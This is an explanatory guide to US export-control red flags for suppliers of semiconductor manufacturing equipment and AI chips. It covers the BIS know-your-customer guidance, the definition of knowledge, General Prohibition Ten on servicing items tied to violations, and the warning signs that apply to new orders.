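# Export-Control Red Flags: When Chip and Equipment Suppliers Must Pause Before Shipping or Servicing

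## What export controls on chips require, and what a red flag is

Under United States export law, a red flag is a circumstance that gives a supplier reason to suspect that a transaction will violate the export rules or is connected to a violation. The supplier has to resolve the suspicion before going ahead. For chips and chipmaking equipment, this duty applies to new sales and also to repairing, installing and upgrading equipment that the supplier shipped years ago.

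Suppose a chip factory in China asks a toolmaker to repair an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon wafers. The toolmaker built the machine, but its records show that it was sold some years ago to a company in another country. The machine may have reached China lawfully, through a dealer, before any control applied to it. Or someone may have brought it in later without the licence then required. In that case a violation has already occurred, and US law forbids anyone who knows of it from servicing the machine. The toolmaker cannot yet tell which happened, so it has to stop and ask before it sends a technician.

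### Who needs a licence, and for what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover exports of commercial items and of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as happened to the etching machine. An in-country transfer changes the item's end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. For example, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that rent out computing power. If a data centre starts supplying significant volumes of it to companies headquartered in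 China after its chips have arrived, that change of use can require a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

According to BIS's step-by-step guide for exporters, whether moving an item requires a licence depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and on the conduct of "US persons".

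Classifying an item means finding its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code on the Commerce Control List. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment). ECCN 3A090 covers certain high-performance chips, while 3B001 and 3B002 cover machines for making chips, which the rules call semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no specific ECCN are classified as EAR99. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) specifies that a software key takes the ECCN of the software it unlocks, or the matching software ECCN if it unlocks hardware. A toolmaker that sends a customer only a renewal code may therefore be exporting a controlled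 item.

The most important destinations here are those in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. The chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group. Since October 2023, BIS has required licences for the equipment in 3B001 and 3B002 that is essential to making advanced chips when it is bound for Macau or a D:5 country.

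The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. In December 2024, BIS added a number of parties to it, partly because companies had asked the government to identify the factories that make advanced chips. BIS still told suppliers to keep checking for red flags. Exports to an unlisted factory can need a licence because of what the factory makes, and the end-use and end-user rules apply even to EAR99 items unless BIS provides otherwise.

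Export controls on chips cover some work by US persons as well as goods. In October 2022, BIS restricted US persons' "support" for the development or production of certain chips in China. Its definition of support includes servicing, so an American engineer may need a licence to work on a machine with no US parts.

BIS reviews each licence application under a stated policy. The strictest policy that matters for chips is a presumption of denial, under which BIS will normally refuse. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 opened certain AI chips to case-by-case review, but kept the presumption of denial when those chips are reexported to, or transferred within, Macau or a D:5 country. The review policy also matters to the toolmaker. If the etching machine would have faced a presumption of denial when it entered China, it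 probably entered without a licence.

The EAR can apply to foreign toolmakers. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain items made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Each rule covers a particular combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses. BIS created two of them in October 2022, for advanced computing items and supercomputers, and added new ones in December 2024 for chipmaking equipment. The newer rules also cover some machines because of their components, such as a chip that nobody could have produced without US technology. Modern machines contain many chips, so BIS treats even one chip in equipment of the listed types as a red flag that the machine falls under its rules.

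### What counts as an advanced chip

BIS designed the chip controls to hold back China's production of advanced chips without greatly disturbing the ordinary chip trade. It regards that production as contributing to military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. BIS concedes that such targeted controls are more complex than broad ones. Suppliers have to deal with much of this complexity, because an otherwise lawful sale to a factory making older chips may need a licence if the factory next door makes newer ones.

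The dividing line is the definition of an "advanced-node integrated circuit", or advanced-node chip, in section 772.1 of the EAR. In the text of August 11, 2026, BIS's *Part 772* sets these thresholds:

- **Logic** (chips that compute): a non-planar transistor architecture, or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less.
- **NAND** (flash memory, for storage): 128 layers or more.
- **DRAM** (working memory): a memory cell area under 0.0026 square micrometres, or a memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

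Meeting any one of these is enough. A non-planar transistor rises above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. A "node" is a generation of manufacturing technology, which BIS defines using a table in a 2016 industry roadmap. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a die (an individual piece of silicon) that let makers stack memory dies.

In the density test, a single die's density is its capacity divided by its area, and a stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint. A die that holds 8 gigabits on 60 square millimetres has a density of about 0.13 gigabits per square millimetre, which is under the limit. A stack of four such dies holds 32 gigabits on the same area, a density of about 0.53, so the stack is an advanced-node chip even though none of its dies would be on this test.

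These figures can change. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reported a DRAM cell-area limit of 0.0019 square micrometres in the December 2024 rule, and the limit later rose to 0.0026. The definition covers cells smaller than the limit, so the increase widened it. A factory producing DRAM with cells of 0.0022 square micrometres would have been outside the definition on this test before the change and is now inside it. A supplier that last classified a customer at the end of 2024 may be relying on an outdated classification.

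### The definition of a red flag

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, describes red flags as "abnormal circumstances in a transaction" which indicate that an export may be headed for an inappropriate end use, end user or destination. The guidance lists examples to illustrate what should cause reasonable suspicion, but a circumstance that isn't on the list can still be a red flag.

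A supplier may rely on what a customer says about the use of the goods, without verifying it, unless a red flag appears or an express requirement of the EAR applies. Once a red flag appears in information that reaches the firm, the supplier must inquire into the end use, end user or ultimate destination. If it cannot explain the circumstance and goes ahead anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation. In law, that term covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

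BIS writes that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", but the later entries on the list are slightly at odds with that. The early entries only describe things a seller might notice. BIS tells suppliers in several of the newer ones that they must resolve the flag before proceeding, and it states in one that it will treat two connected buildings as a single facility unless it has advised otherwise. A compliance officer would be unwise to read that statement as only an illustration.

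### How the list grew

The first twelve flags date from the 1990s; the EAR's citation history for the supplement begins in March 1996. They describe how a buyer who might be planning to divert goods behaves. The customer may refuse to discuss the end use, offer cash for something very expensive, name a freight forwarder as the final destination, or order goods that don't fit its business, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. These early flags already mention chipmaking equipment, as an example of a product that would be of little use in a country without an electronics industry.

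BIS extended its list of red flags to parts for military items and spacecraft in 2013 and 2014. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) introduced the first flags written for the chip controls. They shift the focus from how a buyer behaves to what its factory has advertised that it can make, what it intends to make, and for whom.

In December 2024 BIS added eight more red flags, numbered 20 to 27. They applied from December 2, although companies had until the end of that month to comply with most of the new equipment controls. Some concern a factory's technology level or its physical connection to another factory. Others concern new customers who seem to be standing in for a party on the Entity List.

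Two of the eight flags added in 2024 concern maintenance. Flag 22 covers requests relating to an item whose licence history is uncertain, as with the toolmaker and the etching machine. Flag 23 covers requests to service an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. The older list mentions service only in flag 7, which warns of a customer who *declines* routine installation, training or maintenance. A buyer who plans to divert a machine may not want the supplier's technicians to see where it ends up, but someone who already has a diverted machine needs them to keep it running. With the 2024 additions, suppliers therefore have warning signs to watch for both when they sell a machine and when they are later asked to service it. The additions also cover possible past violations, whereas the general definition of a red flag mostly concerns where an export is going.

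The last two flags were added in 2025, and the status of both has been unsettled. Flag 28 came in January with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and for the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The flag warned cloud providers about helping certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model whose weights fall under ECCN 4E091. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Flag 29 came on September 30, 2025, with a rule that extended the restrictions on listed parties to their affiliates. Under this flag, a supplier that knows a foreign party to the transaction has an owner on the Entity List, or on a separate list of military end users, would have to work out the percentage that such owners hold. If it cannot, it would need a licence wherever the owner's listing requires one, unless an exception applies.

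### The list in December 2026

In May 2026 BIS still listed all 29 flags. Two decisions in November 2026 bear on the last two.

| Flags | Added | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1990s | General signs of diversion | In force |
| 13–14 | 2013–2014 | Military and spacecraft items | In force |
| 15–19 | October 2023 | Advanced chips and supercomputers | In force |
| 20–27 | December 2024 | Factories, new customers, foreign-made tools, servicing | In force |
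| 28 | January 2025 | Training AI models for foreign customers | Its ECCN no longer exists |
| 29 | September 2025 | Ownership by listed parties | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions it removed. Flag 28 depends on that ECCN, so it no longer applies to any model weights. The same rule amends Parts 732 and 772 of the EAR, which contain the red-flag list and the advanced-node definition. Companies that keep their own copies of either should replace any made before November 19 and check the new text for changed thresholds and new or reworded flags.

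Flag 29 is temporarily suspended along with the ownership rule. BIS first suspended the rule for a year, to November 9, 2026, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Unless BIS acts again, the duty to work out ownership percentages takes effect on that date. A supplier that waits until January to ask customers who owns them will be starting late. Even during the suspension, a listed owner may be reason enough for suspicion under the general definition, because the list of flags is only illustrative.

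## When suspicion becomes knowledge, and what knowledge forbids

The export rules forbid a supplier from going ahead with a transaction with *knowledge* of a violation. Suspicion alone does not make the transaction unlawful, but the rules define knowledge broadly enough that ignoring a suspicion can count as knowledge.

In the etching machine example, the toolmaker learns that the serial number on the repair request belongs to a machine it sold to a company in another country. The mismatch raises the suspicion that someone brought the machine into China without a licence. If BIS later opens a case, it will look at what information the toolmaker had and what it did in response, including whether it asked how the machine got there, and will argue from those facts that the toolmaker knew.

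### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge in section 772.1 of the EAR. In the August 2026 text, the definition covers both "positive knowledge" that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. It also applies where a rule uses "know", "reason to know" or "reason to believe".

Awareness is a state of mind, so the definition allows it to be inferred from conduct. A service manager who reads an engineer's report of the wrong serial number and schedules the repair anyway shows "conscious disregard" of a known fact. A manager who tells engineers to stop writing down serial numbers shows "willful avoidance of facts".

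The definition sets no percentage for "high" and does not quite cover carelessness. It requires awareness, even though "reason to know" sounds like a test of what a sensible person would have noticed. A supplier that honestly overlooked a discrepancy can therefore argue that it did not know. The more obvious the warning sign, the weaker that argument is, because it is harder to believe that nobody saw it.

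*From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on an NYU compliance blog, describes a BIS settlement based on what the exporter had reason to know, not only on what it knew. The post treats this as an escalation in BIS's use of the definition of knowledge, though the wording is old. It dates the high-probability standard to 1996 in the EAR and to 1988 in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, where the standard matters most for bribes that companies pay through agents. BIS (2004) proposed amending the definition, but the wording it quoted as current is essentially the wording in force in 2026.

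For a service request, the relevant circumstance is that a violation has occurred in connection with the machine. This is a legal conclusion, which the toolmaker must draw from the machine's classification, its arrival date, the controls then in force, and whether anyone obtained a licence. If the etching machine reached China in 2021, its arrival cannot have violated the chip-equipment controls of October 2022, although an Entity List restriction or an older control might have applied. If it instead arrived in 2025, falls under 3B001, and would have faced a presumption of denial on any licence application, the most likely explanation is that nobody had a licence. The toolmaker would still have no proof, but it would be close to being aware of a high probability of a violation, and a decision not to ask would count against it.

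### Whose knowledge counts

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS warns that a firm can be liable for a violation because of what one of its employees knew. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. The limits of imputed knowledge are less certain. Commenting on BIS's charge that a company called Amplifier Research acted with knowledge, Export Law Blog objected that neither the definition of knowledge nor section 764.2 settles when a company knows something, or whether it knows everything that any of its employees knows.

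Ordinary American agency law fills part of the gap. In general, a company has notice of a fact if an employee knows it and it matters to that employee's duties. That would cover a field engineer who sees the wrong serial number, but probably not an accountant in another division who hears gossip about the customer.

It is harder to judge what a firm knows when the information is scattered across its offices. A sales office in one country may know who bought the machine, while a service desk in another knows where it is now. Neither has noticed anything odd, and only someone with both records would see that the machine has moved. BIS's guidance makes it risky to rely on that separation. Under the guidance, firms should set up procedures so that responsible senior officials can evaluate what employees know, and failing to do so "could be regarded as a form of self-blinding".

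Tips from outsiders raise a similar problem. GW Thompson Law discusses a case in which BIS alleged knowledge after an outsider tipped off the exporter, although the charging letter did not address whether the recipient had read the message. Under the definition's wording, an unread email is weak evidence of awareness, though it would be stronger evidence against a firm that routinely left such warnings unopened.

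BIS uses the term "self-blinding" for a firm's avoidance of information that would otherwise reach it. Its example is a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell potential customers not to discuss the real end use, end user or destination. Such a policy would not protect the firm from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty. The equivalent in servicing would be a toolmaker that normally receives diagnostic data from its machines but switches off the feed for customers in China. The guidance covers information that comes to a firm "in the normal course of business", so it does not oblige a toolmaker with no such feed to build one, unless a red flag or an express rule requires further checks.

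### What General Prohibition Ten forbids

Once a supplier has knowledge, the rule that stops it is General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR. As set out in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, it applies when a person knows of a violation connected with an item subject to the EAR, whether the violation lies in the past, is imminent or is only planned. That person may not:

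- buy, sell, order, lend or finance the item;
- export, reexport, transfer, transport, forward or remove it;
- store, use, conceal or dispose of it, "or otherwise service" it, "in whole or in part".

Section 764.2(e) makes nearly the same list of acts a violation, and the text in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* adds negotiations to facilitate any of them. A toolmaker that knows of a violation could breach the section by agreeing on the price of a repair, even if it never sends a technician. Congress also wrote the ban, including its coverage of servicing, into statute in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), as shown in the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*.

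The phrase "or otherwise service" ends a list that includes storing and transporting, which suggests that "service" has a wide meaning here. BIS takes it to include maintenance. In flag 22, on uncertain licence history, BIS says that requests to service, install, upgrade or otherwise maintain a machine could lead a supplier to violate section 764.2(e). The ban applies "in whole or in part", so it covers replacing even a single pump.

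The ban also covers use, so it applies to a factory that knowingly runs an unlawfully imported machine. A toolmaker that learns of the unlawful import halfway through a repair can't simply take a faulty module back to its depot, because removing, transporting and storing the module may all be banned. It may need BIS's permission even to correct the violation.

The EAR contain no licence exceptions to General Prohibition Ten. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without an individual licence, on stated conditions.

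The prohibition covers only items subject to the EAR. A US-origin machine stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but a foreign-made one may not be covered unless a foreign direct product rule or its US content brings it in. The violation must also be connected with the item in question. If a factory smuggled in one machine, the smuggling alone does not forbid a toolmaker from repairing another that the factory bought lawfully, though the toolmaker would have good reason to check the second machine's papers.

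### Why an innocent firm can commit a new violation

General Prohibition Ten applies to anyone who knowingly deals with an item that has been involved in a violation, no matter who committed that violation. Suppose a dealer moved the etching machine into China in 2025 without a required licence. If the toolmaker learns of this in 2026 and repairs the machine anyway, it commits its own violation, as does a bank that knowingly finances the repair. An earlier repair made in good faith would not have breached the prohibition, because the toolmaker did not yet know about the dealer's violation.

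BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* restates the ban as covering everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". That section of the EAR deals with Libya and shows how long the effect of a violation can last. After the United States lifted its comprehensive embargo on Libya, companies still had to take section 764.2(e) into account if they dealt with goods that someone had shipped there illegally during the embargo, because lifting it did not make those shipments lawful.

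The same reasoning applies to chip equipment, where the controls often change. In the December 2024 rule, BIS moved some high-aspect-ratio etching machines, which cut very deep and narrow holes, from ECCN 3B001 to the new ECCN 3B993. BIS decided that these machines did not warrant a licence requirement for the whole of China, because factories also use them to make older chips. If someone took one into China in mid-2024 without the licence then required, the later change did not cure the violation, and a toolmaker that checks only the current classification would miss it.

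Such a rule appeals to the US government because it can still have an effect after the original offender is out of reach. A chipmaking machine needs spare parts, software and skilled technicians, and a factory that obtained one unlawfully will probably have to get them from someone else.

### Unlicensed exports, and the penalties

Civil liability for an unlicensed export does not depend on knowledge in the same way, as the wording of BIS's general prohibitions shows.

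| Rule | What it forbids without authorisation | Does the rule require knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| General Prohibition One | Exporting an item that needs a licence because of its classification and destination | No |
| General Prohibition Five | Exporting to a prohibited end user or end use | Yes ("knowingly") |
| General Prohibition Ten | Dealing with or servicing an item connected with a violation | Yes |

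In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties under the export statute then in force without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the law. A service department that has cleared up a machine's history therefore still has to check whether the replacement part itself needs a licence for China. If it does, a toolmaker that ships the part without one is liable even if it honestly believed that no licence was necessary.

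The maximum civil penalty was $374,474 per violation in August 2026, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations. ECRA allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is greater, as it often will be for chipmaking equipment. The maximum for a $3 million repair contract would be $6 million. BIS can also charge separate transactions as separate violations, so a series of service visits could multiply the total penalty.

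Criminal liability requires more than knowledge as the EAR defines it. The offender must have acted "willfully", which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum criminal fine in BIS's text is $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting or obtaining items subject to the EAR. A toolmaker that depends on American components might fear this more than a fine. The government can seize property, and the Defense Department can suspend a violator's right to contract with the US government.

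### Is the pause itself a legal duty?

A supplier clearly must not proceed with knowledge of a violation. It is debatable whether proceeding with an unresolved red flag is itself a violation. BIS says it does not intend its guidance to change or interpret the EAR, yet the flags it added in December 2024 read like instructions. BIS calls for suppliers to resolve flags 20 to 23, 25 and 26 before proceeding, and for additional due diligence on flags 24 and 27.

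A lawyer who thinks that red flags create a duty can start with the words "must resolve", which are a strange way to describe a piece of evidence. The general part of the guidance also refers to a "duty to check out the suspicious circumstances", and BIS called it a duty to exercise due diligence in an older version on its website, *Know your customer guidance*.

The way BIS introduced the flags supports this reading. BIS put them into the Code of Federal Regulations through a published rule and gave them their own compliance date, which suggests that compliance is mandatory. Courts often ask whether an agency sought public comment before issuing a text that it treats as binding, but that test helps little here because ECRA lets BIS issue binding export rules without prior comment.

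Flag 29, on ownership by listed parties, also appears to have legal force. It imposes an "affirmative duty" to determine ownership percentages, and when BIS suspended the ownership rule, it also suspended the amendment to the red-flag list. BIS would have had little need to do that if the flag had no legal force.

The opposing case is that the flags only describe circumstances from which BIS may infer knowledge. The best evidence for this is the disclaimer, which BIS left in place when it added the new flags. BIS also introduces the whole list as "possible indicators" of an unlawful diversion. It warns that a supplier that cannot explain a flag but goes ahead runs the risk of having had knowledge, and it does not describe a separate offence of failing to resolve a flag. BIS justifies even flag 22 by the need to avoid violating section 764.2(e), which would be unnecessary if ignoring the flag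 were already a violation.

BIS has written an explicitly binding pause elsewhere. Its December 2024 rule created a licence exception for some high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Under certain conditions, a supplier may send the memory to a packaging site, which joins it to other chips and returns the finished product. If the number of memory units that come back differs from the number sent by more than 1 percent, BIS treats the discrepancy as a red flag. The supplier must resolve the discrepancy before passing on the finished chips or shipping more memory to the parties involved. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. These requirements are binding because they are terms of the exception itself, in section 740.25.

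The view that the flags are evidence fits the text better, mainly because of the disclaimer. BIS may have suspended flag 29 simply because it was suspending the whole ownership rule and had no reason to keep one part of it. But the disclaimer is hard to reconcile with some of the flags, especially flag 27, whose treatment of connected buildings certainly looks like an interpretation of the EAR.

The two views lead to different results when a supplier ignores a flag and the transaction turns out to be lawful. For example, the toolmaker might repair the etching machine without asking questions, and records might later show that the machine entered China lawfully in 2021. If the flags create a duty, BIS could still bring a case, because section 764.2(a) forbids failing to do what the EAR require. If the flags are only evidence, there was no violation for the toolmaker to know about, and the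 repair was lawful as long as the parts and the technician's work needed no licence of their own.

They also differ over what BIS has to prove. If there is a duty, BIS need only show that the flag was present and that the supplier went ahead without resolving it. Otherwise, BIS has to show a violation connected with the machine and that the supplier was aware of that violation. A supplier that inquired seriously but reached the wrong answer then has a much better defence.

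If the machine did enter unlawfully, the dispute matters far less, because ignoring the flag would be strong evidence of knowledge. A supplier that has just received a repair request does not know whether the machine entered lawfully, and it would be reckless to proceed in the hope that it did, whichever legal theory is correct.

### Warnings about whole classes of goods

A supplier usually has to piece together its knowledge from its own records, but BIS can make this much quicker by announcing that particular goods are probably connected with a violation.

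After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States imposed new licence requirements on aircraft going to Russia. In March 2022, BIS began publishing a list of individual planes that had flown there in apparent violation of the EAR. It warned that anyone, anywhere, who refuelled, maintained, repaired or supplied spare parts for a listed plane without authorisation risked breaching General Prohibition Ten. A repair company in a third country might have had nothing to do with the original flight, but once the plane was on a public list, the company would have had difficulty claiming that it did not know about the apparent violation.

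BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on May 13, applies the idea to Chinese AI chips. It names three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but also covers any chip that meets the thresholds of ECCN 3A090 and comes from a company that is located or headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS presumes that General Prohibition Ten applies to these chips, so even using one without authorisation could be a violation.

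BIS infers from how the industry works that designers of such chips probably used American software or technology, had the chips made on machines derived from it, or both, which would make the chips subject to the EAR. There is then a high probability that someone needed a licence at one or more points: when the design files went to the factory, when the finished chips came back, or when certain parties on the Entity List took part. Unless someone obtained that licence, a violation probably occurred.

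The argument has a gap, because a transaction that very probably required a licence was a violation only if nobody obtained one. BIS could point to a particular plane and flight in the aircraft case, but for the chips it relies on a general inference about how companies designed and made them. To address the gap, BIS tells companies that before using a chip for which they have no authorisation, they should confirm with their supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the chip back from it. A buyer with reliable proof of both would have a good answer to the presumption. BIS also promises not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains one of the chips solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing.

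Lawyers have described the guidance's effect in different ways. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) says BIS was notifying companies everywhere that the chips were likely to be the product of a violation. *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Freshfields, 2025) goes further, concluding that the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use of the chips. *Rescind and Replace* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) describes the guidance and two companion documents as an attempt to get companies to adopt stricter "voluntary" checks by threatening enforcement. Lichtenbaum's description is closest to the legal mechanism. The guidance creates no licence requirement of its own, but a company will find it much harder to deny that it was aware of a high probability of a violation. For a company that can't get proof from its supplier, the result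 may be much as Freshfields describes.

The guidance appears to remain in place, though the latest evidence is some months old. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10*, an entry in a database that tracks government measures, still listed it as adopted. BIS did not amend Part 736 or Part 764 of the EAR in its remote-access rule of November 2026, so General Prohibition Ten and section 764.2(e) are unchanged. Even if BIS withdrew the Ascend guidance, the prohibition would still bind a company that already had good reason to think a chip was unlawfully made. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not BIS has listed the item.

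## Warning signs in new orders for chipmaking equipment and AI chips

BIS's red flags for new orders roughly follow the sequence in which sales staff usually learn about a sale: who wants to buy, what they want, and only later where the goods will go. Each flag has innocent explanations. A supplier that knows them can ask more useful questions than whether the goods are for a prohibited use, since every customer will say they are not.

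### Who is asking

Suppose a toolmaker receives an inquiry from a Chinese company founded eight months ago. The company isn't on the Entity List, but one of the toolmaker's engineers recognises the head of its etching team, who used to do the same job at a listed firm. Flag 24 applies when a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed party. The suspicion is stronger if the toolmaker once sold the listed party the kind of machine the new company is asking about. BIS counts process engineers who lead teams as technical leaders, so searching the company register for directors' names could miss the connection.

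Staff overlap between a new customer and a listed firm is suspicious because the Entity List identifies companies largely by name. A listed firm can set up a new company in weeks, but replacing the people who know how to run its production line would take much longer. Engineers also change jobs for ordinary reasons, so one team leader who left the listed firm three years ago proves little. The overlap is much harder to explain if five team leaders left in the same month and the new company's first order repeats the listed firm's last one. The toolmaker should ask when they moved, who finances the new company and where its factory is.

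Flag 25 applies when a new customer asks for an item or service that the supplier designed or modified for another customer that is now on the Entity List. Toolmakers often adapt machines to one factory's process, and the adapted part may have a number that appears in no catalogue, so a new customer who quotes that number must have learned it from someone. BIS infers that the new customer has taken over the operations for which the listed firm needed the part.

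The best answer to flag 25 is that the modification has since become a standard option, as shown by sales to unrelated factories. The new customer might also say that it bought the listed firm's old machine and needs parts for it. That would explain the part number, but the sale of the machine may itself have needed a licence.

Distributors normally buy pumps, seals and other goods that they can keep in stock. It is odd for one to order a machine that the supplier customises for one factory and installs with its own staff, because a distributor with no factory will never use it. Under flag 21, the supplier must find out who will. If the arrangement is honest, the distributor can easily explain that it is handling customs and payment, and name the factory. The supplier then has to check that factory as if it had placed the order itself. It isn't enough for the distributor to say it will find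 a buyer later, because the supplier can't customise a machine for a factory nobody has chosen.

BIS applies the same reasoning to AI chips and supercomputers, whose suppliers would also normally know the end user. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also requires chip exporters to check whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

### When BIS sends a letter

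A supplier may also learn about a suspicious customer from BIS. In July 2024, BIS published guidance describing several kinds of letter it sends to companies about parties that pose a diversion risk.

BIS sends a "red flag" letter to tell a supplier that a named customer may have passed on goods in breach of the rules. The letter creates no licence requirement, but the supplier has to make further inquiries before dealing with that customer again. BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a supplier that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Even a convincing account of the end use from the customer doesn't remove that requirement, and can only help the supplier's licence application.

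"Is informed" letters can cover products as well as parties. In August 2022, Nvidia received one for exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, six weeks before BIS published its first general controls on such chips.

BIS usually sends these letters privately, so two toolmakers can receive the same inquiry from the same factory when only one of them has been told that BIS suspects the factory. The other may have no red flag to resolve. A toolmaker that received a letter would have almost no chance of successfully claiming ignorance later, even if the letter went to the legal department and the sales desk never saw it. A sensible firm flags the named parties in its order system the day the letter arrives.

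### A machine too advanced for the factory

Once the supplier knows who the customer is, it can ask whether the order makes sense. Suppose a factory that makes 28-nanometre logic chips with flat transistors orders a machine that etches away silicon-germanium while leaving silicon almost untouched. The factory's present process doesn't use that step, but chipmakers need it for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel on every side.

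Flag 20 arises when a non-advanced factory orders equipment that it would not need at its technology level. BIS takes the mismatch to indicate that the factory makes advanced-node chips or intends to. Flag 16 arises when a customer says the goods are not for advanced-node chips, but manufacturers use such goods exclusively or predominantly for that purpose. A written assurance does little to resolve flag 16, because the customer's denial is part of what raised the flag.

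A factory with an old logic process may have a legitimate need for an unusual machine if it also makes image sensors, power chips or tiny mechanical parts. Its engineers should then be able to say at which step the machine will run, on which product and at what volume, and the toolmaker's engineers can judge whether that is plausible. Or a salesperson may have quoted a more capable model than the customer needed, in which case the customer should be willing to accept the simpler one.

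A machine like this usually needs a licence for China because of its ECCN, whatever the factory makes, but the flag still matters for the rest of the order. Pumps, spare parts and measuring instruments that need no licence for an older factory can need one for a factory that makes advanced-node chips. If the etching machine shows that the factory is moving to a more advanced process, the supplier can no longer treat the pumps as routine.

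Flag 15 applies when a customer's website or marketing materials from before October 7, 2022, indicated that it could develop or produce advanced-node chips. BIS announced its first broad chip controls on that date, which gave factories a reason to stop advertising their technology. This is presumably why BIS asks suppliers to look at the older material. An old brochure, conference talk or archived web page may be more informative than the current website.

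Such a claim can also be innocent. Companies advertise processes that never reach production, and a design firm may have meant chips that another company made for it. The supplier should ask whether the factory ever sold chips made with the process and what happened to the production line.

Flag 18 applies when the supplier knows that a customer intends to develop or produce supercomputers or restricted chips in the future. Purchasing staff often reveal such plans without being asked, because they want to know whether the machine can be upgraded later. If a customer orders a machine for 28-nanometre production and asks for a quotation on a 14-nanometre upgrade, the upgrade request is relevant to the first sale.

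### The building and the chips inside the machine

The delivery address can raise a red flag even when the order itself does not. Under flag 27, a supplier has to make further inquiries if the customer's factory is physically connected to one that produces advanced-node chips. BIS gives the example of a bridge or tunnel between two buildings. Wafers, staff and machines can move through it, so a machine delivered to the customer's factory could soon be used in the advanced-node one.

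The supplier may first notice the connection between the buildings on a site plan, or when the installation team asks how to get a large crate inside. It should then ask what passes through the connection. BIS lists a bridge, a tunnel "or other connection", which leaves some doubt about what counts. A shared clean room surely qualifies. A pipe that carries cooling water to both buildings is also a connection of a sort, although wafers can't move through it. BIS treats connected buildings as one facility, even if there is evidence that the factories are managed separately, unless it has issued an advisory opinion clearing them.

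A foreign toolmaker also has to check whether its own machines contain chips. Under flag 26, even one chip in a machine of the listed types is a warning that the machine meets the product scope of BIS's foreign direct product rules.

To resolve this flag with evidence, the toolmaker would have to show that the chips in its machine don't derive from US technology, software or tools in the ways the rules cover. A modern machine has chips in its controllers, sensors and power supplies, many of them already inside components the toolmaker buys, and few chip factories work without American equipment. Most toolmakers will find it easier to assume that the machine is within the product scope.

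Whether the sale needs a licence still depends on where the machine is going and who will receive it. One rule applies to machines bound for Macau or a D:5 country, and another to certain parties marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. BIS has also exempted exports from some countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. A Dutch firm and a Singaporean firm selling the same machine to the same Chinese factory can therefore face different licence requirements under American law, though the Dutch firm will still be subject to Dutch controls.

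### Buyers of AI chips and servers

Chipmaking machines are huge, few in number and hard to run without the maker's help. AI chips are small and valuable, and a smuggler can resell them to anyone with a server rack, so the warning signs for chips relate more to whether the buyer is a real data centre.

One of the documents that BIS published alongside its Ascend guidance in May 2025 deals with this kind of diversion. Its red flags include:

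- a customer that bought few or no advanced chips before October 2022 and many more afterwards;
- a last-minute change in the payment, so that the money comes from a country or company that was not part of the deal;
- a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run what it is buying.

BIS also advised suppliers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it.

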